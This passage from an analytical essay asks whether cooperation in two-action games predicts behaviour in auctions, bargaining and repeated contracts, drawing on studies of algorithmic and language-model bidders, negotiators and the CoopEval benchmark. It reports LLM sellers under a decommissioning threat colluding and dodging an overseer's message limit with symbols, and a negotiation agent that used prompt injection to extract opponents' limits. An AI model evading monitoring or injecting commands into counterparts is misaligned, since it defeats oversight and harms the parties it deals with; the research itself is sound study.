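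A similar guarantee of near-competitive prices in price competition does not carry over to this auction. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that a broader class of algorithms almost never uses actions that repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions would remove. An action is strictly dominated if a single other action earns more whatever the rival does. In their pricing game, this elimination leaves only prices near the competitive one. In the first-price auction, it removes no bids, because all losing bids earn zero. The theorem still holds there, but it doesn't rule out low bids.

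In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied many features of the auctions and algorithms at once. For Q-learners with constant values, revenue was nearly the same under first-price and second-price rules. Second-price auctions raised more revenue when bidders used contextual bandits, algorithms that estimate the payoff of each bid from current circumstances without planning for later rounds. First-price auctions raised more when bidders used budget pacing, which adjusts bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions. Rawat notes that large advertising platforms mostly use pacing systems, which differ greatly from Q-learning.

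Low revenue is also weak evidence of collusion. Rawat points out that it could come from too little experimentation, sensible budget management or punishment of rivals. Bichler and colleagues show that second-price auctions can raise more revenue than first-price auctions even in equilibrium, if bidders maximise their return on each unit spent rather than their profit.

### Language-model bidders

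A language model may bid too low without colluding. In a second-price auction with private values, no bid does better than one's true value, whatever the others bid. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid below their value in such auctions, whereas people tend to bid above theirs. Experiments on collusion therefore need a one-shot baseline to distinguish this error from cooperation.

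Shah and colleagues compared the bidding errors of AI models with those of people. The models' errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. Like people, however, three large models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions. A small model showed the opposite pattern, and a reasoning model bid so close to equilibrium that there were hardly any errors to compare. These comparisons concern individual bidding, so they don't show which formats encourage collusion.

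Auction formats also differ in how many options a bidder faces at once. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), sealed bids are in cents and values go up to $49, so there are nearly 5,000 possible bids up to that value. In the ascending clock auction, the price rises in steps of 50 cents, and at each step a bidder only decides whether to stay or leave. Shah and colleagues found that clocks brought bids closer to the theoretical benchmark for every model with enough data. A long series of two-action decisions can therefore produce different behaviour from one decision with thousands of options, even when the aim in both is to bid up to one's value. The number of options may not be the whole reason, because bidders in an open clock auction also see when others leave.

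Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied collusion directly, in a market where both buyers and sellers name prices. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers valued it at $80. In each of 30 rounds, agents could name any price in cents and trade one lot. In some sessions, sellers could message one another. An overseer could read these messages and punish blatant collusion by limiting later messages to five characters. In the "urgency" condition, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that did not maintain healthy profit margins.

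The last column below is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot.

| Condition for GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price | Total seller profit | Approximate lots sold, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

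Sellers who could send messages asked for higher prices than those who could not. They also tried to coordinate more often, according to another model that rated their private reasoning. Their total profit was lower, although the confidence intervals overlap. They seem to have lost sales by asking for too much. Selling every lot at $90 would have earned sellers $1,500, more than twice their profit in any condition.

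Agrawal and colleagues treat prices over $90 as above the competitive level. But with five buyers and five sellers who can each trade one lot, every price between $80 and $100 makes supply equal demand, so $90 is only the midpoint. A price of $96 could result from hard bargaining by sellers who aren't cooperating with one another. This is especially likely in the urgency condition, because the message also told sellers that management was scoring their average trade price.

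Oversight lowered prices when there was no urgency but had almost no effect under urgency. Some sellers tried to get around the message limit with symbols such as a downward arrow. The experiment does not separate the effect of the warning from that of the limit, and it used models from 2025.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) places language models in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction and shows them the lowest bid that would have won. Its results are therefore best compared with those of the Q-learners that had this feedback and bid about 0.90, not those of the Q-learners without it, whose auctions earned 0.24.

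Bidders that share a model can also reduce the seller's revenue without communicating or deciding to cooperate. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) attributes this to correlation between their bids and reports a replication with language-model agents. Suppose two bidders each bid 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. If they choose independently, the winning bid averages 0.55. If the shared model leads them to choose the same bid every time, the winning bid averages 0.50. Each bidder still bids 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, so a check on each bidder's average bid would miss the change.

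### Bid rotation and market division

When both bidders bid 0, the winner is chosen at random. If they learn only whether they won, the loser cannot tell whether it lost the random draw or its partner cheated. Bid rotation, in which bidders take turns winning, avoids this problem. In the illustration above, the bidder whose turn it is bids Δ and the other bids 0. If the wrong bidder wins, both know that someone cheated.

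Rotation requires more patience in a first-price auction, because a bidder has to give up the whole item when it is the other's turn. With a very small step, grim trigger supports rotation if δ / (1 − δ²) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 0.62 rather than 0.50. Rotation is much easier in a second-price auction. The chosen winner can bid close to its value while paying only the other's low bid, so a cheat would have to pay nearly the full value to win. Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate a threshold of just 0.03 on their grid. Their second-price bidders still did not collude, and without a memory they could not keep track of whose turn it was.

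Players in a two-action game can also alternate, but counting low bids as cooperation and high bids as defection would misclassify rotation, in which bidders take turns winning. When two bidders rotate in a second-price auction, one bids high and the other bids low in every round. The measured cooperation rate would be 50%, and each round would look like one bidder exploiting the other, although both are following the same collusive scheme.

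A symmetric two-action game also leaves out which bidder values the item more. Suppose two bidders' values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they compete, they earn 1/3 between them on average. If they take turns winning at a price near 0, they earn 1/2, but the item often goes to the bidder who values it less. If the bidder with the higher value always won at that price, they would earn 2/3. Rotation therefore achieves only half the possible gain from collusion, even though the price is as low as it can be. A single cooperation rate cannot measure both how low the price is and how often the item goes to the bidder who values it more.

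*Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) examines a real, long-running cartel of firms that bid for public contracts in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the lowest bid normally wins. The cartel allocated contracts among its members without side payments and settled conflicts by vote. Firms that were not supposed to win had to submit cover bids, deliberately unattractive offers that make an auction look competitive. The study estimates that the cartel raised prices by about 45% or more. In a two-action game, a cover bid would be indistinguishable from an ordinary losing bid.

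Market division gives each bidder its own items, customers or regions. Suppose two identical items are for sale in every round of the illustration, and each bidder wins one for Δ while bidding 0 on the other. Each earns 1 − Δ per round. A bidder that cheats can also take the other's item for 2Δ, earning an extra 1 − 2Δ once. If the two then compete on both items, the cheat earns Δ per round. For steps smaller than 0.5, the threshold for δ is exactly 1/2. On a fine grid, market division therefore requires less patience than rotation, because neither bidder has to wait for its turn. Agrawal and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which language-model agents selling several goods specialised in different ones and raised prices by 25%.

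### What carries over to auctions

The auction evidence does not support applying a level of cooperation from simpler games to auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz kept the allowed bids, values and algorithms the same and changed only the payment rule, and revenue fell from 0.95 to 0.24. A single cooperation rate from a two-action game could not predict both outcomes.

Some effects of changed conditions have better support. Cooperation fell as groups grew in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's two-action experiment with people, and a third bidder also made collusion harder for Banchio and Skrzypacz's algorithms. In Rawat's simulations with constant values, the number of bidders had the largest effect on revenue, with more bidders raising it by about 11% of the average. Two bidders with equal values should already push the price close to that value, so the increase probably reflects weaker bid suppression.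 Greater patience restored collusion among Banchio and Skrzypacz's three bidders. This also agrees with the two-action theory, even though these bidders could not punish one another.

The effects of other conditions depend on the bidders and the rules. Feedback can help or hinder collusion depending on how an algorithm uses it, and the auction format that earns the seller more varies with the bidding software. The ranking of language models can also reverse when the rules change, so a comparison under one auction rule may not hold under another. In Chupilkin's markets, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains from trade when a central mechanism matched sealed offers, but only 35% when traders arrived one at a time and could accept standing offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 64% to 81% with the same change.

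The evidence that retaliation, which sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, does the same in auctions is weak. The best-known low bids came from algorithms without the memory needed to retaliate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of language models inferred punishment from price correlations, the agents' own writing or tests with implanted plans. More direct evidence from an auction would show how the other bidders respond when one of them bids one step too high, and whether that response makes the higher bid unprofitable.

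## Bargaining

Two parties who bargain must settle the terms between themselves, unlike bidders in an auction, and there is no deal if they can't agree. "Cooperation" can therefore mean several things that a two-action game does not separate.

### Agreement, joint value and division

A researcher can judge a negotiation by whether the parties reach an agreement, whether they find the agreement with the most joint value, and how they divide that value. Suppose a buyer and a supplier have to settle a delivery date and a payment date. The buyer gains 8 points from its preferred delivery date and 2 from its preferred payment date. For the supplier, the numbers are reversed.

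| Result | Buyer | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They meet halfway on both dates | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The buyer gets its way on both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each gets its way on the date it values more | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Two agents that meet halfway on every issue look cooperative, but they earn only 10 of the 16 points available. To earn all 16, each has to find out which issues matter more to the other and concede those. Negotiation researchers call a case like this integrative. A negotiation over a single price is distributive, because a higher price just moves money from the buyer to the seller.

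Reducing bargaining to two actions hides these differences. Suppose two agents divide 10 coins, and each can make only a soft or a tough demand. Two soft demands give each agent 5 coins, a tough demand against a soft one gives the tough agent 8 and the soft agent 2, and two tough demands end without a deal. If one agent is always tough and the other always soft, they lose no coins but divide them unequally. If both are soft in half the rounds and both tough in the rest, they divide the coins equally but lose half of them. In both pairs, half of the demands are soft, so the cooperation rate is 50%.

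This is a game of Chicken, so it isn't a prisoner's dilemma either. The best reply to a tough demand is to give way, since 2 coins are better than none. The discount-factor test doesn't apply here because it assumes that defection is the best reply to defection.

### Alternating offers and the smallest coin

The standard theory of bargaining over a fixed sum comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). In its model, one player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the sum by a discount factor δ.

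Suppose that whoever proposes asks for a share x. The responder can take 1 − x now, or reject and get x in the next round, which is worth δx today. The proposer leaves just enough for the responder to accept:

1 − x = δx, or x = 1 / (1 + δ).

With δ = 0.95, the first proposer gets about 0.513 and the other player 0.487, and they agree at once.

Rubinstein proved that no other division is possible if players never make threats they would not want to carry out. *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) uses a shorter argument by Shaked and Sutton. Let M be the most and m the least that a first proposer can get in any equilibrium without such threats. A responder who rejects an offer becomes the next proposer, so rejecting is worth at least δm and at most δM. Therefore M = 1 − δm and m = 1 − δM. Subtracting the second equation from the first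 gives M − m = δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal.

Patience can help both players in the prisoner's dilemma by making cooperation easier to sustain, but in this model it affects only the division, because the players agree immediately at any δ below 1. When the two discount factors differ, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂). A first proposer with δ = 0.95 gets 69% of the sum if the other player's δ is 0.90, so its extra patience leaves the other player with less. One could not predict this from an experiment showing that patient agents cooperate more in a dilemma.

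The unique division also depends on players being able to divide the sum as finely as they like. Suppose they divide 100 and both expect a 70–30 split whoever proposes. The first player can ask for 71, leaving 29. The other accepts, because 30 a round later is worth only 28.5 now. The first player can profit from a small extra demand like this, so the 70–30 split is not stable.

Now suppose there are only 10 coins, with δ still at 0.95, and both players expect a 7–3 split whoever proposes. The smallest extra demand is a whole coin. If the first player asks for 8, the other can take 2 coins now or wait for 3, which are worth 2.85, so it rejects. Even a player who expects all 10 coins loses only half a coin by waiting a round, so it would rather wait than give up a whole coin. Nobody can therefore gain by asking for more, and all 11 divisions from 10–0 to 0–10 are equilibria.

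With 1,000 coins, no fixed split is an equilibrium. A fixed split holds only if neither share exceeds 1 / (1 − δ) coins, which is 20 here, and at least one player must expect 500 or more. A player who expects 500 coins loses 25 by waiting, so the other can demand up to 24 more and still get a deal. In the narrow set of equilibria that remains, the split depends on who proposes. For example, the first player could ask for 519 whenever it proposes, and the second for 506. Van Damme and colleagues show that the first proposer's best and worst equilibrium results differ by at most about 1 / (1 − δ) coins, or 2% of the sum here. As the coins get smaller, both results approach Rubinstein's solution.

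The result depends on the size of the smallest unit of money relative to the cost of waiting, so a fine grid alone isn't enough. Van Damme and colleagues calculate that if two people bargain in cents at a yearly interest rate of 10% and each round takes a minute, every division of $50,000 is an equilibrium. For software that exchanged an offer every second, the same would be true of sums up to about $3 million. If a prompt sets no cost of waiting, every division is an equilibrium even when money is perfectly divisible. An experimenter who wants to compare language models with Rubinstein's prediction therefore has to choose both the unit and the cost of waiting.

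Coarse units can also delay agreement, which is impossible in the divisible game. With 10 coins, one possible outcome is that the players agree on a 5–5 split only in the fifth round, when it is worth about 4.07 to each. Until then, each proposer demands everything and the other player refuses. Neither makes a reasonable offer earlier because a player who departed from this pattern would get nothing from then on.

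A known last round makes the difference even larger. If money is divisible and there are 100 rounds, the first proposer gets a share of 0.510, almost the same as with no deadline. With 10 coins, the player who makes the final proposal gets at least 9 of them. In the last round, that player can keep 9 and offer 1. One round earlier, that player would refuse 8, because 9 coins a round later are worth 8.55, so the other player has to offer 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Replacing divisible money with 10 coins would therefore change the predicted division from nearly equal to about nine to one.

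These results describe what perfectly calculating players could sustain. Van Damme and colleagues doubt that a tiny money unit or a minute's interest affects how people actually bargain. They object that Rubinstein's theory includes the negligible effect of interest but leaves out the equally negligible effect of the money unit, which counteracts it. Neither effect is negligible when players divide 10 coins, and an experiment with a short menu of offers is closer to that case than to dividing $50,000 in cents.

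### The same offer with different alternatives

Extra options can change behaviour even when the person responding to an offer has the same choice as before. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, showed this with a simplified ultimatum game. A proposer chooses one of two ways to divide 10 points, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

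In each of four games, the proposer chose between 8/2, which gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and an alternative that varied by game. Responders stated in advance how they would answer each possible offer, so 45 pairs of people produced 45 answers to every offer. The counts below come from *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, which reanalyses the experiment. The last column shows what the average agreement rate would be if these proposers and responders were matched at random.

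| Alternative to 8/2 | Proposers who chose 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 14 of 45 | 20 of 45 (44%) | 86% |
| 2/8 | 33 of 45 | 12 of 45 (27%) | 80% |
| None (both offers were 8/2) | – | 8 of 45 (18%) | 82% |
| 10/0 | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 (9%) | 91% |

In all four games, responders who faced an 8/2 offer could accept it and get 2 or reject it and get 0. Yet they rejected it five times as often when the proposer could have offered an equal split as when the only alternative was to offer nothing. Falk and colleagues conclude that preferences over final divisions can't fully explain such rejections. Those preferences may explain some of them, since 18% of responders rejected 8/2 even when the proposer had no choice.

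Changing the available offers affects the agreement rate and the division differently. People rejected 8/2 most often when the alternative was 5/5, but pairs in that game would still agree more often than when the alternative was 2/8, because most proposers switched to the equal split. Proposers could have switched out of self-interest, since 8/2 earned them 4.4 points on average after rejections, while 5/5 earned 5.

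The alternatives may matter because they change how kind an offer seems. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) asked 111 students to rate the kindness of offers from −100 to +100. The average rating of 8/2 was −72 when the other person could have chosen any whole-number division of 10, −48 when the only alternative was 2/8, −32 when there was no alternative, and −9 when no more generous offer was possible. The rejection rates in the experiment follow the same order, though the two studies addressed different questions.

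Falk and Fischbacher formalize this. They define an offer's kindness as the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor between 0 and 1. For an 8/2 split, the difference is always −6. The factor is 1 if the proposer could reasonably have offered more and lower otherwise, so the same offer is less unkind when the proposer had no better offer to make.

The questionnaire also suggests that a simplified menu can preserve how people judge an offer. When Falk and Fischbacher cut the 11 possible offers to three (8/2, 5/5 and 2/8), the rating of 8/2 barely changed, from −72 to −71. The short menu kept the equal split, which people used as the standard for judging the other offers. But the rating of the generous 2/8 offer rose from 62 to 75. *The relevance of equal splits* describes a related experiment in which replacing an exactly equal split with one that slightly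 favoured one side made fair offers less common. Dividing 11 coins instead of 10 could therefore change how people bargain, because 11 coins can't be split equally.

A learning algorithm trained only to maximize its own points would learn to accept 2 in all four games. A language model might behave more like people, because its training text contains many judgements about fairness. Teo's review of earlier studies concludes that language models make more equal offers than people and reject fewer unfair ones. If a model almost never rejects 8/2, the proposer's alternatives can have little effect on its answer, and an experimenter would need a less generous offer, such as 9/1, to see whether they matter. The test would be easy to run, because only the proposer's other option has to change in the prompt.

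### Negotiation between language models

In open negotiation, agents write messages and can propose any terms they like. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent negotiated with every other in three scenarios, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was a distributive negotiation over the price of a chair. The other two were integrative negotiations, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a job candidate. Every agent was told that it could walk away.

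Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on the total value they created, the value they claimed for themselves, the number of turns they needed, and how their counterparts felt about the negotiation. They then had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on self-interest. The three bargaining outcomes responded differently to these traits:

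| Outcome | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | No significant effect |
| Joint value, once there was a deal | No significant effect | Lower |
| Agent's own gain, once there was a deal | Lower | Higher |

In the integrative scenarios, warm agents earned more points across all negotiations, including failed ones, because they reached deals more often. Warmth was associated with more deals but not with better ones, a pattern we would miss by asking only whether it makes an agent "more cooperative".

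The lower gain per deal doesn't necessarily mean that warm agents conceded more. Suppose half of all counterparts will accept a deal that gives the agent 60 points, and the other half will accept only one that gives it 30. A cold agent that closes deals only with the first group averages 60 points per deal and 30 per negotiation. A warm agent that closes deals with both groups averages 45 per deal and 45 per negotiation, even though it gets the same terms as the cold agent from the first group. Comparing only successful negotiations can't show whether warm agents conceded more or also closed deals with counterparts who offered less.

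It is also uncertain whether warmth caused the extra deals. Participants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may have differed in other ways, such as how thoroughly they told the agent to prepare. Adding a few friendly sentences to a random half of the prompts would be a better test.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments in the 1980s, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod found that "nice" programs did best, and Vaccaro and colleagues see their warm agents as strong support for his finding. But niceness and warmth are similar mostly in name. A nice program is never the first to defect, and it benefits because other programs reciprocate in later rounds. Warmth in the competition is a style of writing, with more frequent gratitude and positive language, and a warm agent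 can still refuse every concession. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, so agents could not earn a reward in a later one. At most, the direction of the effect carried over from the dilemma to the negotiation, and the mechanism must have been different.

The agent that claimed the most value used an action that doesn't exist in a dilemma. It used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever the other agent then offered less than its revealed limit, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a tactic from the negotiation author Chris Voss. Counterparts rated these negotiations among the worst in the competition, which lowered the agent's overall ranking. An experiment that restricts agents to a menu of offers would exclude this strategy and overstate how well agents do when the other side can write anything.

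The overall winner told its agent to analyze its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and to hide this analysis from the other side. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition, and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. An agent can therefore do well on all three outcomes at once, even though warmth and dominance each involved a trade-off.

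Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents. People's ratings of how a negotiation felt correlated at 0.54 with those of AI counterparts, so the AI ratings are informative but can't replace the human ones. The work has practical relevance, since Walmart began using automated negotiation for supplier contracts in 2022. But the results come from prompts for one small model, and a stronger model might resist prompt injection or respond less to a friendly tone.

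Every agent in the competition used the same model, so the results do not show how model strength affects bargaining. Teo cites work by Kitadai and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which agents with better reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to the human results. In the theoretical solution the proposer keeps almost everything, so better reasoning may make divisions less equal. It might not have the same effect when bargainers can also find ways to increase the total value they divide.

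### The same agents in a dilemma and a negotiation

The most direct test of whether cooperation in a dilemma predicts success in bargaining is to measure both in the same agents. Some of the studies that Teo reviews come close to this. Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and also divided money more fairly. Mei and colleagues gave OpenAI models several bargaining games, a public goods game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with 88,595 people. On average, the models showed more concern for others than people did in both kinds of game.

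The bargaining in these studies consists mostly of ultimatum and dictator games. In a dictator game, one player decides how much to give the other, who can't refuse. In an ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then there is no deal. Neither game lets the players make counter-offers or trade one issue for another. The comparisons also cover only a few models. Finding one model that is both fair and cooperative doesn't show that the more cooperative of two models would negotiate better.

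The competition prompts would allow a stronger test. An experimenter could have agents with these prompts play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on the same model, then correlate each agent's cooperation rate with its deal rate, its joint value per deal and its own gain per deal. With 200 agents, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.07, so a correlation of 0.2 would be detectable. If warm prompts also lead agents to cooperate in the dilemma, agents that cooperate more should reach deals more often but gain less from each one. Some prompts would be hard to apply, since an agent told to ask probing questions can't do so when it may answer only with C or D. Allowing messages before each choice would solve that problem, but the dilemma would then no longer be the simple game whose results researchers want to extend.

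## Repeated contracts

A deal specifies what each side should do but doesn't make either side do it. It is a formal contract if a court or a payment platform enforces the terms, and a relational contract if nobody outside enforces them and it holds only because each side values its future dealings with the other. Standard incentive theory assumes perfect enforcement. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) works out what changes when the parties have to rely on their relationship instead.

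Two players who cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have a very simple relational contract. In a contract between a buyer and a worker, the worker chooses how much effort to put in, and the buyer sets the fixed pay and may promise a bonus that no court will enforce. The buyer may have only a rough measure of the worker's effort, and either side can propose new terms or leave. The two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperate and defect, capture only the choice between keeping a promise and breaking it.

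### Graded effort and a promised bonus

Suppose that in each round a worker chooses an effort e, which produces output worth e to the buyer and costs the worker e²/2. Both earn zero if they part. The joint surplus, e − e²/2, is highest at an effort of 1, where it is 0.5.

The buyer promises a bonus of e²/2, which just covers the worker's cost, so the buyer keeps the whole surplus. Once it has the output, it could save e²/2 by refusing to pay, but the worker would then leave and the buyer would lose the surplus in every later round. The promise is credible if

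e²/2 ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] (e − e²/2).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms reduces this to e ≤ 2δ. The highest effort the pair can and would want to sustain is therefore the smaller of 1 and 2δ.

If the worker can choose only effort levels 0 and 1, cooperation requires δ to be at least 1/2, so there is none at δ = 0.3. With graded effort, the pair can sustain an effort of 0.6 at the same δ, which gives a surplus of 0.42, or 84% of the maximum. Adding a single middle level of 0.5 to the two-level choice would give them 75%.

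The coarse model understates cooperation here because the cost of effort rises faster than effort itself. Reducing effort from 1 to 0.6 cuts the buyer's temptation by 64% but the surplus by only 16%. If the cost were e/2 instead, both would shrink in proportion to effort, and every level of effort would require δ ≥ 1/2, as in the continuous dilemma with neutral payoffs.

Pay also lets the two sides divide the surplus, which players limited to C or D cannot do directly. At δ = 0.3, the buyer could pay 0.30 in advance and a bonus of 0.09 afterwards. Each side would then earn 0.21 per round, and neither would gain by breaking its promise.

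### Effort that the buyer cannot see

Levin shows that when one party can't observe the other's effort (moral hazard), the best relational contract needs just two levels of pay. Restricting a model to two pay levels may therefore not change its results, but restricting it to two effort levels can make them misleading.

Suppose that e is now the probability that a job worth 1 succeeds, and that the buyer sees only success or failure. A worker who expects a bonus b for success chooses e to maximise be − e²/2, which gives e = b. To obtain an effort of e, the buyer has to promise a bonus of e, which is more than the e²/2 it needed when it could see effort. Even if the worker pays an advance fee that leaves the buyer with the whole surplus, the promise is credible only if

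e ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] (e − e²/2), or e ≤ 4 − 2/δ.

The table shows the highest effort, up to the ideal level of 1, that the pair can sustain.

| δ | Effort of 0 or 1 only | Graded effort, visible | Graded effort, only success or failure visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two-level model understates cooperation at δ = 0.3 if the buyer can see effort, and overstates it at 0.5 and 0.6 if the buyer can't. A worker limited to two levels can shirk only by dropping to 0, which guarantees failure, so a bonus of 0.5 is enough to prevent shirking. If effort is graded, the worker can cut it slightly and still probably succeed, so preventing shirking takes a bonus of 1, which the buyer is more tempted to withhold.

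### Exit, renegotiation and changing conditions

In most repeated games, a dissatisfied player still has to play the next round. If the buyer and worker can instead leave and earn a combined 0.1 per round elsewhere, they have less to lose from a broken promise. At δ = 0.3 with visible effort, this lowers the highest sustainable effort from 0.6 to about 0.47. If their combined earnings elsewhere would exceed 0.15 per round, they can't sustain any effort.

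As in the three-action game, renegotiation can undo a punishment that hurts both sides. With pay, however, the parties can punish an offender without stopping work. A worker who shirked can return for pay that only covers its costs, and a buyer who withheld a bonus can return by paying the full value of the output in advance. The offender then earns zero, as it would if the relationship had ended, but the pair still produces the surplus.

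The value of a relationship can also change over time, whereas a standard repeated game has the same payoffs in every round. *Pay-for-(Persistent)-Luck* (DeVaro, Kim and Vikander, 2014) shows that a firm relying on a relational contract can credibly promise its chief executive a larger bonus in good times than in bad. The size of the difference depends on the discount factor and on how long good times tend to last. In the model, a formal contract would set the same bonus in good times and bad.

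### Formal contracts between language models

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares formal contracts with other ways to support cooperation. It includes the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma, and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each player chooses among four prices in the traveler's dilemma and between two actions in the other games.

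The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. Each model gave a percentage for every action, and a program drew one using those percentages.

Researchers tested four mechanisms, including repetition, reputation and mediation. Under repetition, the same players met again and saw what each had done. Under reputation, players met new partners each round and saw how those partners had played before. In one version, they also saw the history of those partners' earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a program choose for them based on how many players had delegated to it.

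Under the fourth mechanism, each model proposed a contract, all of them voted, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed. A contract assigned a whole number to each action. A player who took that action received that many points from the others, or gave them points if the number was negative. The transfer for an action could not depend on what the other players did.

In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average payoff when everyone cooperates.

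| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's past only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer chain of partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
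| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most games. Contracts led to the highest average score, but repetition did better in the trust game.

The average trust score measures only how often investors invested, so it is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems. If the investor invests, the two players earn 20 points between them, whether the partner shares (10 each) or keeps everything (0 for the investor and 20 for the partner). If the investor doesn't invest, they earn 8 between them. A partner who exploits an investor therefore doesn't lower the average.

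Repetition worked much better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game or the traveler's dilemma. The discount-factor test doesn't predict this difference, since the threshold for the public goods game is the same as for the prisoner's dilemma, and the threshold for the traveler's dilemma is lower.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9. This made little difference under repetition, but it is a weak test of whether a longer future encourages cooperation, because even 0.7 meets both theoretical thresholds. Under reputation, when agents saw only their partners' past play, average payoffs were highest at the lowest chance of another round, the opposite of what the incentives suggest.

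### Proposing, signing and dividing the gains

The contracts were harder to design in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, paying 1 point more for cooperating than for defecting is enough to remove the temptation to defect. In the trust game, the difference has to be 10 points. In the traveler's dilemma, paying 1 point more for $5 than for any lower price makes both players naming $5 an equilibrium. For $5 to be at least as good as any other price whatever the other player does, the contract has to pay 2 points more for $5 than for $4, and 3 points more than for $2 or $3.

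Tewolde and colleagues checked each proposal against this stricter standard. Proposals made cooperation the safest choice in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's proposals met it 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. In the traveler's dilemma, Claude's proposals usually made $5 an equilibrium but didn't meet the stricter standard.

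Outside the trust game, players unanimously approved at least one contract in about 70% to 90% of cases, and all of them signed the winning contract even more often.

A signed contract can still divide the gains unequally. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player earns if all defect. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each earns if all cooperate. Claude's average is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.62, but contract payments can leave a cooperative model worse off than if all players defected.

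The last column of the table comes from a simulation of selection that starts with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increases the shares of those that earn more than average. This raised the average score to almost 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but lowered it without a mechanism. The models did not change, so the simulation shows what would happen if users switched to the more successful of these six. It doesn't show whether a newer model or one trained to exploit the mechanism would also cooperate.

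### Which contracts agents may write

An earlier study, *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), applied contracts to learning algorithms. One agent proposed payments that depended on what happened in the game, and any other agent could veto them. Once all the agents had accepted, none of them could break the contract, because the program changed their rewards directly.

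Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the agents' total reward if the proposer can write any payment rule within certain limits and everyone sees the full state of the game. But the proposer takes all the gain, because it only has to offer the others what they would earn without a contract. Limiting the payments could make the division fairer but might reduce the total.

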